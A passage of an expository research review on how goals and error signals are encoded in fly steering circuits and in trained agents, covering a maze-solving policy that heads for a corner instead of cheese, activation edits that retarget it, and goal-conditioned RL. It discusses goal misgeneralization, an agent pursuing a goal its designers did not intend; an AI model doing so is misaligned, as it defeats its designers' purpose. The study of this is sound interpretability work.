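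If the cells simply passed on these sums, each group's total would be the same at every heading, because the troughs of each wave cancel its crests. But a PFL3 cell's firing rate rises more steeply as its input grows, so a group's total is highest when the crests of the two waves coincide. Squaring each sum is a simple stand-in for this curve. For waves of equal height, the average outputs of the right and left groups are then

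R = 1 + cos(h − g + s)

L = 1 + cos(h − g − s)

and the turning command is

R − L = −2 sin(s) sin(h − g)

When the fly faces 30° to the left of its goal, R is about 1.79 and L about 0.87, so the fly turns right. At 30° to the right of the goal, the two values swap and the fly turns left. When it faces the goal, both are 1.38 and the command is zero. A language model also compares two codes using offsets to determine where to break a line.

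The fly can rest exactly on its goal, unlike the car under the proportional rule, because it doesn't need a constant turning command to keep its heading. Mussells Pires and colleagues built a model of the whole group from the fly's wiring diagram. The model's turning command reached zero at the goal on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06° across goal directions.

The formula also gives zero when the fly faces directly away from its goal. A small deviation would start only a slow turn back toward the goal. Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turn fast there, and they attribute the extra speed to another group, the PFL2 cells. These receive a copy of the heading shifted by 180°, so they are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. When the researchers activated them artificially, the flies turned, but often in an unpredictable direction. PFL2 activity depends on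 the difference between heading and goal, but it sets the gain of the correction, not its direction. A researcher who measured only the size of the error could easily mistake a similar unit in an artificial network for an error signal.

Recordings from single PFL3 cells support the comparison. Mussells Pires and colleagues found that a cell's response to the same heading changed markedly with the fly's goal. A formula that adds a heading wave to a goal wave and applies a nonlinear function to the sum accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the averaged responses, but only about 30 per cent in unaveraged recordings. Each cell responds to a particular combination of heading and goal. The error appears only in the difference between the total activity of the right cells and that of the left cells, so a search of single units could miss it.

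Westeinde and colleagues measured these totals and found that the difference between them roughly followed the predicted sine curve. Their genetic method labelled both PFL2 and PFL3 cells. They attribute the signal mainly to PFL3 because PFL2 cells recorded alone were most active when the fly faced away from the goal, while the mixed signal was highest when it faced close to the goal direction.

### Injecting and removing the error

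When Mussells Pires and colleagues stimulated PFL3 cells on one side for two seconds, flies turned towards that side in 92 per cent of trials. Stimulating a similar-looking cell type with different connections had no such effect. The result passes the injection half of the correction test. It also looks like a pushed action, although two seconds is too short to show whether the flies would have settled on a new heading.

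Researchers have also changed the heading that the fly perceives. *Fruit flies find their way* describes flies that turned by an angle consistent with how far the experimenters had rotated their internal compass. In a similar experiment, reported in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, researchers made the heading bump jump by stimulating cells that normally signal turns. Although the flies' actual heading had not changed, they typically turned to correct the resulting error in perceived heading, in the direction that would bring the bump back by the shortest route. The bump returned to its starting position in 40 per cent of trials.

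These results and those from the FC2 stimulation fit the diagnostic that moving the setpoint one way should act like moving the perceived state the other way. They don't show that the two effects are equal, because none of the experiments compared matching shifts of the two bumps in the same fly.

Removing the error signal was harder. Mussells Pires and colleagues used a toxin to block the output of PFL3 cells, but their genetic tools reached only about 10 of the 24. The remaining cells might still have supported some goal directions, so the researchers tested six. They blew air at a fly from one direction for 30 seconds, since flies walk into the wind. Then they turned the air off, made the bar jump by 180° and measured whether the fly returned to the remembered direction. Flies with silenced cells held between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer of the six directions than control flies. The model predicts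 a loss of about this size when 7 to 17 cells are silent.

The effect is modest. It appeared twice in the main experiment, weakly the first time (p = 0.04) and very clearly the second, but a different blocking method and a different genetic line gave only weaker trends. Partial silencing also can't show whether correction would stop if all 24 cells were silent. Silencing the EPG heading cells gave a clearer result. Those flies still walked into the wind while it blew but didn't return to the remembered direction afterwards, so the damage was specific to steering by the compass.

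A system that fails to correct an error may still have a target. Flies sometimes ignore a jump of the bar. Westeinde and colleagues compared ignored jumps during wandering with corrected jumps during straight walking, and found smaller voltage changes in the PFL2 and PFL3 cells after the ignored ones. They suggest that the brain adjusts how strongly heading and goal signals drive these cells. A similar weakening could also explain why some language models stop correcting late in a task, and a researcher could check this by measuring the model's representation of the target and its error signal separately.

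### Running the tests on artificial networks

The tests that depend on editing are much easier in an artificial network. A researcher can set a target code to an exact value, silence a whole component, and rerun a situation from the same starting state with and without the edit. In a simulator, the researcher can also repeat a disturbance as often as necessary.

Swapping activations between runs gives a sharper test of whether a network compares its setpoint with the current value. Suppose a network controlling a car has a setpoint of 100 and a speed of 90 in one run, and a setpoint of 80 in another. If the researcher copies only the activations that encode the setpoint from the second run into the first, a comparator should produce an error of −10, and the car should slow down. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) scores a proposed algorithm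 by the proportion of such swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. If a quantity is spread over many activations, the researcher can transform them into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates and transform the result back.

Separate encoding is harder to establish in a trained network than in the fly. Biologists can sort the fly's cells into types by shape and connections, and the wiring diagram had already suggested that PFL3 cells compare heading with goal. A network's units don't come in known types, and the same units may carry both the target and the perceived state.

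A working circuit can also be irregular. Mitchell and Webb (2026), in *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, designed one with compass cells at 350°, 10°, 90° and 200°, plus five steering cells and three goal cells with irregular connections. After an optimisation program had chosen the connection strengths, the circuit could follow a changing goal, as the fly model does. The compass cells and the goal cells can each represent every direction as long as every gap between neighbouring preferred directions is less than 180°. A researcher who searched a trained network for a neat ring could miss a circuit like this.

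The freedom to choose new coordinates also makes false positives more likely. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the transformation can be arbitrarily complex. Even untrained networks with random weights scored over 80 per cent on the swapping test. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a comparator unless the researcher restricts the transformation, for example to a linear one, and checks that the same method fails on a random network. The restriction could hide a target that the network encodes in a more complicated way. But it needn't hide one encoded like the fly's heading, because a linear probe can read the sine and cosine of an angle from the position of a bump even when it can't read the angle itself.

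## Maze agents: finding and editing the marker for the target

One early search for a target inside a trained policy used a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found activations that mark where the cheese is, and could often send the mouse elsewhere by changing one of them. This nearly passes the test for control of the resting place. But the cheese is visible in the network's input, so the marker may be a perception of an object that the weights make the mouse approach, rather than a stored target.

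### Cheese or corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the maze to study training that avoids the problem. It credits Evan Hubinger with the idea of a navigation task whose target is usually in the same place.

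During training, the cheese was placed at random within the top-right 5 by 5 squares of each maze. Reaching it earned a reward and ended the attempt. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights, and was trained on 100,000 mazes. It has no memory, and at each step it receives a small image of the whole maze and either moves the mouse one square or leaves it in place.

In these mazes, the cheese and the top-right corner nearly always lay along the same route. Mini and colleagues separated the two by placing the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse then went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others, and in a few it reached neither.

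To find out what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner, the researchers collected 5,239 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the two split. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to three features of each maze: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. On mazes held back for testing, the formula correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4 per cent of the time. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese would be right 71.4 per cent of the time, so using the three features removes a little over a third of the errors. The mouse is less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increases.

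The mouse can't walk through walls, so it is odd that straight-line distance to the cheese should matter. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, but the evidence for this is thin. Straight-line distance is highly correlated with number of steps (0.886), and removing it from the formula lowers accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. When the researchers repeated the regression on 13 networks, each trained with a different cheese region, straight-line distance had no weight in three of them and a slightly positive weight in a fourth. The distance from the cheese to the corner is a much more reliable predictor. In all 13 networks, a greater distance predicted a lower chance of the mouse reaching the cheese, and removing this feature lowers accuracy to 75.9 per cent.

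Under the proportional rule, a larger error produces a stronger correction, but here the cheese seems to attract the agent less when it is farther away. This looks more like two competing attractions than one controller with one target.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, or 32,768 numbers in all. The researchers moved the cheese and inspected the grids by eye. The pattern moved with the cheese in eleven channels. Channel 55, for example, has positive values at the cheese's position.

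If these channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, patching in their activations from another maze should change the mouse's behaviour only when the cheese is in a different place in that maze. Mini and colleagues tested this in 200 mazes. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly through the cheese's position, but they also carry something else.

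A broader measure gave weaker results. Across every open square of 30 mazes, swapping in activations from mazes with the cheese at random positions changed the action probabilities by 1.26 per cent on average. Activations from mazes with the cheese in the same place still changed them by 0.88 per cent. For eleven other channels, chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent, so their effect didn't depend on the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast is smaller than their hypothesis predicts, and suggest that they happened to select channels with a large influence on behaviour in general. The decision squares are the fairer test, because the average also includes many corridor squares where the position of the cheese makes no difference to the right move.

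### Moving the marker

The simplest edit sets a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at every step and changes nothing else in the network. The researchers tuned this value by hand on one maze. To choose which activation to edit, they mapped the 16 by 16 grid of activations onto the 25 by 25 grid of the maze, so each activation corresponds to a patch about 1.6 squares wide. The mouse often walked to the chosen patch and ignored the real cheese. In some mazes it did not go to the patch, just as it sometimes does not go to real cheese.

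To measure how well this works across a whole maze, Mini and colleagues used what they call the normalised path probability. For a target n steps away, it is

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n)

where π₁ is the probability that the mouse takes the correct action on the first square of the shortest path, π₂ on the next, and so on. If the path has ten steps and each probability is 0.9, the mouse has a joint probability of 0.35 of walking it without a mistake, but the path scores 0.9. The root removes the penalty for length, so that near and distant squares can share a scale.

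The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes and aimed the edit at each open square in turn. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means the mouse has only a 1.3 per cent chance of walking straight to the target, and 0.695 means 2.6 per cent. These percentages leave out the times when the mouse takes a wrong step, turns back and still arrives. A path can also score well when the mouse usually goes wrong at the only junction. For example, if it takes the right action with probability 0.99 on nine corridor squares and 0.05 at the junction, the path scores 0.73.

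Placing real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, so Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits beyond the eleven channels. The edits also worked less well the farther the target lay from the route between the starting square and the top-right corner, although on average they raised the odds of reaching a square at every distance. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually still went to the top right, which suggests that the corner often attracts it more strongly than an edited marker does.

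### Hiding the cheese

In the same study, the researchers also steered the mouse with whole vectors. To make a "cheese vector", they recorded the activations with the mouse at its starting square, with and without the cheese in the picture, and subtracted the second set from the first. Subtracting this vector at the starting square restores the activations of the maze without cheese. They kept subtracting the same vector as the mouse moved through the maze, although at other squares this is not guaranteed to restore the activations without cheese. In 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector had no effect.

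Subtracting the vector seems mostly to hide the cheese at one spot, rather than reduce the mouse's interest in cheese. A vector that reduced interest should work wherever the cheese is, but this one works in another maze only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, subtracting it produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese, though in a few it didn't. This interpretation would also explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the mouse can already see the cheese.

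There is reason to expect this method to find a percept, because a policy without memory has the same activations whenever it receives the same observation. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, trained such a policy in a small grid with two routes to a goal, then tried to make it prefer the upper one. One method contrasted the activations from runs along the upper route with those from runs along the lower one. At the fork, the policy receives the same observation in both kinds of run, so the difference in activations is zero. The activations differ only after the choice. Adding the resulting vector left the probability of the upper route at 0.41, compared with 0.43 without it. The researchers then fitted a vector to make the actions leading to the upper route more likely, and the probability rose to 0.82. That vector may make those actions more likely without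 changing any target. Mini and colleagues could get a cheese vector by subtraction because a maze with cheese looks different from a maze without it.

### The corner

The top-right corner attracts the mouse even though nothing in the picture marks it as a target. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the cheese from a maze and found that the network still moved the mouse up with a probability of more than 80 per cent. In another maze, the mouse could go up or take a step left that brought it closer to its destination. It went left with a probability of 96 per cent, which a habit of going up would not explain. To test whether the corner was a stopping point on the way to the cheese, Trim and Grayston put the mouse in the corner and the cheese at the bottom left. The mouse moved left, along the direct path to the cheese, with a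 probability below 10 per cent. Each result comes from a single maze, but together they fit an attraction to a place better than a fixed habit or a stop on the way to the cheese.

Because the network has no memory, this attraction must come from its weights acting on the walls and edges in its input. The layers after the convolutional ones have separate weights for each position in the grid, so they can favour one region. The corner could then be implicit in the policy, as the setpoint 20 is implicit in the rule u = 180 − 9p, with no activation representing it.

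Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze study, strengthened the mouse's attraction to the top-right corner. He opened a corridor to the extreme top-right square of a maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this "top-right vector" drew the mouse all the way to the corner, including in mazes where it normally stopped short. Subtracting it had almost no effect. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector combined the effects of the two edits. With a coefficient of 20, the policy broke down and the mouse tended to go down or left.

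Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a priority for the corner, and that adding the vector raises it. However, the two mazes used to compute the vector differ only in their walls, so the vector may instead make the corner look easier to reach. One of Turner's failed attempts supports a perceptual explanation. Adding a top-right vector from a small maze to the network in a large maze made the mouse navigate competently to the middle. Small mazes fill only part of the picture, so the vector may mark where the small maze's corner was.

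*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the attraction in the last convolutional layer, where some channels correspond to directions. When the cheese is in the training region, channel 73 is reliably high if the route to the cheese leads right, and channel 121 if it leads up. When the cheese is elsewhere, these channels often indicate the route to the corner. When channel 73 was high at a decision square, the mouse went right about 98 per cent of the time wherever the cheese was. But with the cheese outside the training region, going right led to the cheese in 33 per cent of mazes and to the corner in 65 per cent.

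The same post then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, where an upward push is usually a mistake. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, up from 40 per cent. The channel therefore pushes the mouse up. By this layer, the network has already turned the pulls of the cheese and the corner into directions, and both pulls act through the same channels, so channel 121 doesn't hold the corner's position. None of these studies found a marker for the corner comparable to the one for the cheese.

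The post's author guesses that the mouse learned to head for the corner early in training and kept some of that tendency after it learned about cheese. Newer experiments make this more plausible. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, most of them on two different objects in succession. Agents were still somewhat attracted to features of the first object after training on a second object that lacked them.

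Brown and Young also offered each agent pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never met. They gave every object a score and predicted the choice from the difference:

P(A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. The scores identified the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of pairs held back for testing. Such orderly preferences might suggest that the network compares stored values, but the scores only summarise behaviour, and the study didn't look for them among the activations.

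### Percept or setpoint?

Mini and colleagues call the eleven channels goal representations. One objection is that the channels encode the position of an object, so editing them gives the policy a false location for the cheese without changing its goal. The weights that read the marker determine whether the mouse approaches, ignores or avoids cheese, and the edits don't change those weights. The cheese vector's behaviour fits this account well.

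One reason to count the marker as a setpoint is that the later layers can use it to guide the mouse around the walls to many different positions. A cruise control also receives its setpoint from outside. The target speed is a setpoint because of how the controller uses it, and it would still be one if a camera read it from a speed-limit sign.

Part of the dispute concerns the choice of controlled variable. Suppose the mouse is in a straight corridor at position m, the cheese is at c, and the push on the mouse is K(c − m). Then c is the setpoint for the mouse's position. But the same rule can be written

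K(0 − (m − c))

in which the controlled variable is the mouse's distance from the cheese, measured with a sign. The setpoint is now zero and c belongs to the percept. Changing c moves the mouse's resting place in either case, so retargeting can't decide between the two descriptions.

The question is more meaningful when an agent can see something without pursuing it, or pursue something it can't see. The fly's goal signal could stay fixed while its heading signal jumped, and flies resumed an old direction after hours in darkness. The mouse, however, has one cheese that is always in view, and its network recomputes the marker from each image, so removing the cheese also removes the marker. On this evidence, it is safer to describe the marker as a percept of the cheese, which fixed weights turn into approach.

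### How the mouse does on the five tests

The eleven channels are good evidence of separate encoding, since they mark the cheese while the mouse is somewhere else. The evidence that the network separately encodes the mouse's own position is weaker. Trim and Grayston saw several channels with high values near the mouse, but the mouse was in the top-right corner of that maze, so the channels may have been responding to the corner.

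The stability test is to move the mouse while the cheese stays put and measure whether the marker shifts. Mini and colleagues don't report this measurement, but their swaps between mazes with the same cheese position changed few decisions, which suggests that the marker depends little on the rest of the picture.

The marker partly passes the test of controlling where the mouse comes to rest. A single edit often redirects the mouse, but not reliably from any start to any target. The path score covers the path only until the mouse arrives, so it doesn't show whether the mouse stays there.

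Nobody has shown that the network compares the marker's position with the mouse's own. Subtracting one position from the other is also the wrong calculation for a maze, because if the cheese is directly above the mouse with a wall in between, the correct first step may be left or down. A convolutional network could instead give the cheese's square a value of 10, the open squares next to it 9, the squares next to those 8, and so on along the corridors. The mouse would then step to whichever neighbouring square had the highest value. Moving the marker would redirect the mouse, as in the experiments, although no unit would compute the difference between the two positions. This method resembles, in simpler form, the planning that researchers have found in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban. It is unknown whether the mouse's network does anything similar.

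The direction channels in the last layer are the nearest thing to an error signal. They are high only around the mouse, and they depend on where the target lies. But any network that chooses between up and right needs something like them, whether or not it compares positions. A better test would use an open room. If the channels carry an error signal, moving the mouse and the cheese one square in the same direction should leave them unchanged, and moving the mouse past the cheese should switch them from "up" to "down". The rebuilt environment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* would suit this test better than the original, because it places walls as random blocks instead of carving corridors. In the original mazes, many squares allow only vertical or only horizontal movement, and the post on channel 121 suggests that such tidy direction channels might not exist without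 this regularity.

The only direct evidence for the correction test comes from zeroing channel 121. The mouse could still navigate afterwards and found more cheese. This shows that the channel contributes to moving up, but a motor command that involved no comparison would do the same.

### Agents with several things to pursue

When an agent sees several objects and goes for one of them, researchers can try to separate seeing from pursuing. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis that builds on the maze study, examines a policy that must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before it can reach a gem. The policy's network has five convolutional layers and is smaller than the mouse's.

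The agent has no separate channels for the blue key and the green key. When the researchers put each object in turn at the end of the same corridor, the same channels responded at different average levels. They then built a maze with four arms, one object in each and no locks. Without edits, the agent took the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first in 94 per cent. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first, but in only 52 per cent. The edits changed the agent's target, and it could still find its way through the maze. The values followed no consistent scale. In an earlier layer, adding just 0.3 sent the agent to the red key, and the researchers couldn't predict which value would select which object.

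The researchers propose that the activations track places the agent still has to visit. Activations in those regions are strongly negative and rise towards zero as the agent collects the objects there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a constant makes the activations resemble those of a later stage of the game, when a different key is next. To test this explanation, the researchers set the activations in three of the four arms to zero, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When they shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the arms whose activations were zeroed, whatever those arms contained.

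This is better causal evidence than most single-activation edits offer, because the network also produces values of zero in normal play. In the same study, redirecting the agent by editing one spot in one channel usually required values beyond the 99.9th percentile of the normal range. But the result doesn't establish a setpoint. Collecting a key also removes it from the maze, so the rise towards zero may partly reflect that the key is no longer visible. A map of places worth visiting also doesn't explain how the network chooses the blue key from among them.

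The search for a goal among the activations failed in a more varied game. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to test Wentworth's retargeting proposal on a transformer with 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. Probes on the agent's activations could predict which item it would gather or make next. But probes on the raw observation predicted this just as well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the sensible next step obvious. Steering with the probes' directions didn't make the agent pursue anything else.

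Changing the agent's weights could give it a new goal. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as points only for killing cows, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 weights were enough to make the original as good at the new task as the retrained copy. Transplanting two sets together usually gave the agent both goals. The researcher interprets this as evidence that the agent has a collection of reflexes, each tied to a particular goal, rather than a shared slot that could hold any target. It is uncertain whether the original agent had even these separate reflexes, because the retraining that produced the transplanted weights may have created them.

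## Goal-conditioned policies: following a supplied goal into the network

A goal-conditioned policy receives the goal as a separate input alongside the current observation, whereas the mouse's network had to find its target in a picture of the maze. A researcher therefore knows the setpoint at every step and can change it without editing the network's activations. The researcher still has to determine whether the network contains a comparator, which would combine the goal and the current state into a signal for the gap between them, or has learned a separate response to each goal. Some designs make the comparison before the policy receives its inputs, or in a second network that runs only during training.

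### Steering by two position codes

*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) describes an early agent of this kind. One part of the agent learned to track its position in a simulated square room from its own speed and turns, with an occasional correction from what it saw. After training, about a fifth of the units in one layer resembled grid cells, mammalian brain cells that fire at regularly spaced places across the floor. This layer's activity is the agent's code for its position. A second, recurrent network chose the actions. It received the current code and, once the agent had found the room's hidden goal, a stored copy of the code from its last visit there. Each time the agent reached the goal, the program moved the agent to a random place, and it had to find its way back.

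The researchers then replaced the stored code with the code for a randomly chosen place. The agent went straight to that place and circled there, although there was no goal. The published figure shows one such run. The circling is consistent with the code acting as a target position, because the agent had never learned to stop. In training, it was moved somewhere else each time it reached the goal.

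Banino and colleagues trained a separate agent without the stored goal code, and it scored no better than a standard agent with no position codes. The code therefore matters for learning the task, but the result doesn't show what an agent trained with the code would do if the code were removed after training.

They also decoded the distance and compass direction of the goal from the activations of the action-choosing network, just after the program had moved the agent. The decoding correlations were 0.17 higher for distance and 0.22 higher for direction than in a comparison agent whose position codes resembled place cells, each active in one region of the room. The agent also headed for the goal more accurately when the decoding error was smaller, though the correlation was weak (about 0.22). This is better evidence than a good fit alone, but the network receives both position codes as inputs,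 so the decoder may have done part of the comparison itself.

Finally, Banino and colleagues silenced a quarter of the units in the goal code. The average score was 126 when they silenced the most grid-like units and 152 when they chose units at random. Silencing the grid-like units also impaired the decoding of distance more. These networks had trained with incomplete goal codes, which gave them a chance to adapt. The researchers expect that silencing units in a network without that training would have been catastrophic.

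The reason to expect a comparison in this agent is that grid codes make one easy. Suppose the agent lives on a line, and its code consists of the remainders when its position is divided by 3 and by 5. At position 4 the code is (1, 4). The goal at position 11 has the code (2, 1). Subtracting the agent's code from the goal's gives

2 − 1 = 1 on the scale with period 3

1 − 4 = −3, or 2, on the scale with period 5

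because a scale with period 5 repeats every five steps. The displacement must therefore leave a remainder of 1 after division by 3 and of 2 after division by 5. The number 7 does, and 11 − 4 is indeed 7. So does −8, which means that the answer is unique only if the goal is at most seven steps away in either direction. Moving the agent and the goal one step to the right gives the codes (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the differences are again 1 and 2, as they should be for an error signal.

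Neither scale alone gives the distance or direction to the goal. The first difference fits a goal one step to the right or two steps to the left, and the second fits two to the right or three to the left. A unit whose activity grows with distance and changes sign at the goal could therefore be found only after the network had combined the scales. The real code is two-dimensional and has more than two scales. In the position-tracking network on its own, the scales clustered around 47, 70 and 106 centimetres.

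Nobody has shown that the agent does this arithmetic. Some of the better evidence for it is behavioural. Without retraining, the agent kept working in a room about 50% longer than its training room, where it scored 367 and the agent with place-like codes scored 176. If the agent had only stored responses to pairs of familiar places, it would have had none for the new part of the room. A direct test would shift both codes by the same displacement and check that the agent's heading stays the same. The false-goal experiment changed only one of the codes.

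### Choosing the action that best matches the goal

In contrastive goal-conditioned learning, the comparison is a formula that the designers wrote. The method comes from Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. One network turns a state and an action into a vector φ(s, a), known as an embedding. Another turns a goal into a vector ψ(g) with the same number of entries. The score of an action is their inner product:

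f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)·ψ(g)

Training needs no hand-written reward. The program takes a state and action from a recorded run and pairs them with a state from later in the same run, then with a state from an unrelated run. It adjusts both networks to maximise

log σ(f for the later state) + log(1 − σ(f for the unrelated state))

where σ again turns a number into a probability. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best possible score is

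f(s, a, g) = log[p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

Here p(g | s, a) is the probability of being at g at some later time after taking action a in state s, with nearer times counting for more, and p(g) is the probability of being at g in general. Only p(g | s, a) depends on the action, so the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to the goal, which makes the score a kind of value estimate.

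A robot can't try every possible movement at each step, so a third network, the actor, learns to produce the actions that score highest. It receives the state and the goal directly, and after training it can run without the two scoring networks, which are called the critic. A researcher who finds a clear comparison between φ and ψ in the critic still has to look for one in the actor.

It is also unclear whether the score measures an error in the control-theoretic sense. The squared distance between the two vectors expands to

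‖φ − ψ‖² = ‖φ‖² + ‖ψ‖² − 2φ·ψ

While the goal stays the same, ‖ψ‖² is constant. If φ also has the same length for every action, the action with the highest inner product is the one with the smallest distance, and choosing it reduces an error. If the lengths differ, the highest inner product and the smallest distance can pick out different actions. For example, let ψ be (1, 0). An action with φ = (1, 0) matches the goal exactly and has an inner product of 1. An action with φ = (3, 2) is 2.8 units from the goal but has an inner product of 3, so the inner-product rule chooses it.

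The direction in which each rule pushes φ makes the difference clearer. Reducing the distance moves φ along ψ − φ, which is a setpoint minus a perceived state and shrinks to zero when they match. Raising the inner product moves φ along ψ, which doesn't depend on φ at all, so nothing tells the system that it has arrived. When φ and ψ both have length 1, only the part of this push that runs along the sphere counts:

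ψ − (φ·ψ)φ

The length of this vector is the sine of the angle between φ and ψ. Like the fly's turning command, it is zero when φ and ψ point in the same or opposite directions.

The original method leaves the vector lengths free, so it maximizes a similarity score. Later versions come closer to reducing an error. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) fixes both lengths at 1 in an agent that learned to build towers of up to eight cubes. Others use the negative of the distance as the score. Even in these versions, φ(s, a) encodes where an action is likely to lead, not where the agent is now, so the gap is between the goal and an expected outcome. The agent corrects by picking the action with the smallest gap, whereas a cruise control calculates its correction from the sign and size of a single error.

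### What the agent pursues before it finds the goal

An agent trained in this way will explore systematically towards a goal it has never reached, although nobody rewards it for exploring. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied why. Their agent always pursues the same goal, and its vectors all have length 1. They show that, under an assumption about how well training aligns the vectors, the actor behaves as if it earned a reward of

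ψ(s)·ψ(g)

in each state s it visits. It goes where its own embeddings resemble the goal's.

At first nearly every state resembles the goal, because the network hasn't yet learned to tell states apart. When the agent passes through a region without finding the goal, training lowers the similarity between the states there and the goal, in theory to zero. Contrastive training does this because it has to distinguish the visited states from one another. A component they all share, such as their resemblance to the goal, doesn't help with that and uses up part of each vector's fixed length. The agent then moves on to places where training hasn't lowered the similarity. Once it reaches the goal, training raises the similarity of the states along the successful path, and the agent follows that path again.

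Bastankhah and colleagues saw both phases in a small Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the agent moves a stack of disks between three locations. Before the first successes, states the agent had visited more often tended to have lower similarity to the goal, and afterwards they tended to have higher similarity. This version stored its vectors in a table instead of computing them with a neural network, so the pattern can occur without one.

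They also edited the embeddings. In a maze of four rooms, they gave the states in one patch of floor the goal's embedding. The agent visited the room containing that patch far more often, and it often detoured to the patch even on runs that reached the true goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's embedding, the agent avoided it and found other routes. In another experiment, they moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal at various stages of training. The agent went to the nearest region that resembled the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself.

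These results are strong evidence that resemblance to the goal drives the behaviour, but the resemblance doesn't measure distance to the goal. In the analysis of the exploration phase, the goal's embedding stays fixed while the embeddings of visited places move away from it, as if training kept recalibrating a sensor while the setpoint stayed the same. The gap is largest for places the agent has already searched without success. Because the actor learns from the critic, the edits show what training teaches the actor to seek, but not whether the trained actor compares two codes of its own.

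### Does the policy use what the goal's code contains?

Other researchers have tried to improve goal-conditioned policies by giving them a better encoding of the goal. Most of this work uses OGBench, a set of simulated tasks in which policies learn from a fixed collection of recorded runs. In its AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to reach a given place in a maze.

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by how many steps away it is from every other state. In a corridor of five squares with the goal on the fourth, the goal's code would be

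(3, 2, 1, 0, 1)

An agent on the second square goes right because its left neighbour is three steps from the goal and its right neighbour is one step away. The code already contains the distance to the goal from every possible position, so the policy only has to look up the entries around its own position and never subtracts that position from the goal's. Park and colleagues prove that such a code always contains enough information for the best possible policy.

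Real tasks have too many states for such a list, so the practical version learns an approximation. It trains an inner product of a state vector and a goal vector to predict a quantity that depends on the number of steps, then gives the goal vector to a separately trained policy. Across 13 tasks in which the policy receives measurements instead of images, these policies succeeded 41 per cent of the time on average, compared with 34 per cent for policies given the goal in its original form. Another version predicts the number of steps from the distance between two vectors, which builds a comparison into the code. In a test of both versions, it succeeded 38 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the inner product.

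An experiment with two puzzles suggests where a policy compares its current state with its goal. In each puzzle, a robot arm has to bring a set of buttons into a configuration shown in a goal image. A network that took in the current image and the goal image stacked together succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts at one puzzle and 65 per cent at the other. When separate networks first compressed each image, success fell to zero on both. The first layer of a convolutional network that receives the stacked images can compare each button with its counterpart in the goal image. If the images are compressed separately, details needed for the comparison may be lost before the two are combined. The early layers of the successful networks are therefore a good place to search for a comparator.

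*DAGR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to build the comparison between state and goal into the goal's code. A fixed code is the same wherever the agent is, so the policy has to infer what remains to be done. DAGR's module instead adjusts the code from *Dual Goal Representations* to the current state. It splits the state and the goal into up to 16 pieces, measures how much they differ in each piece, and adds a bonus that directs attention to the pieces that differ most. Learned gates limit how much of the result enters the code. Success rose from 28 to 82 per cent on the large AntMaze task and from 3 to 62 per cent with a simulated humanoid in a large maze, but fell from 60 to 35 per cent when a robot arm had to move two cubes.

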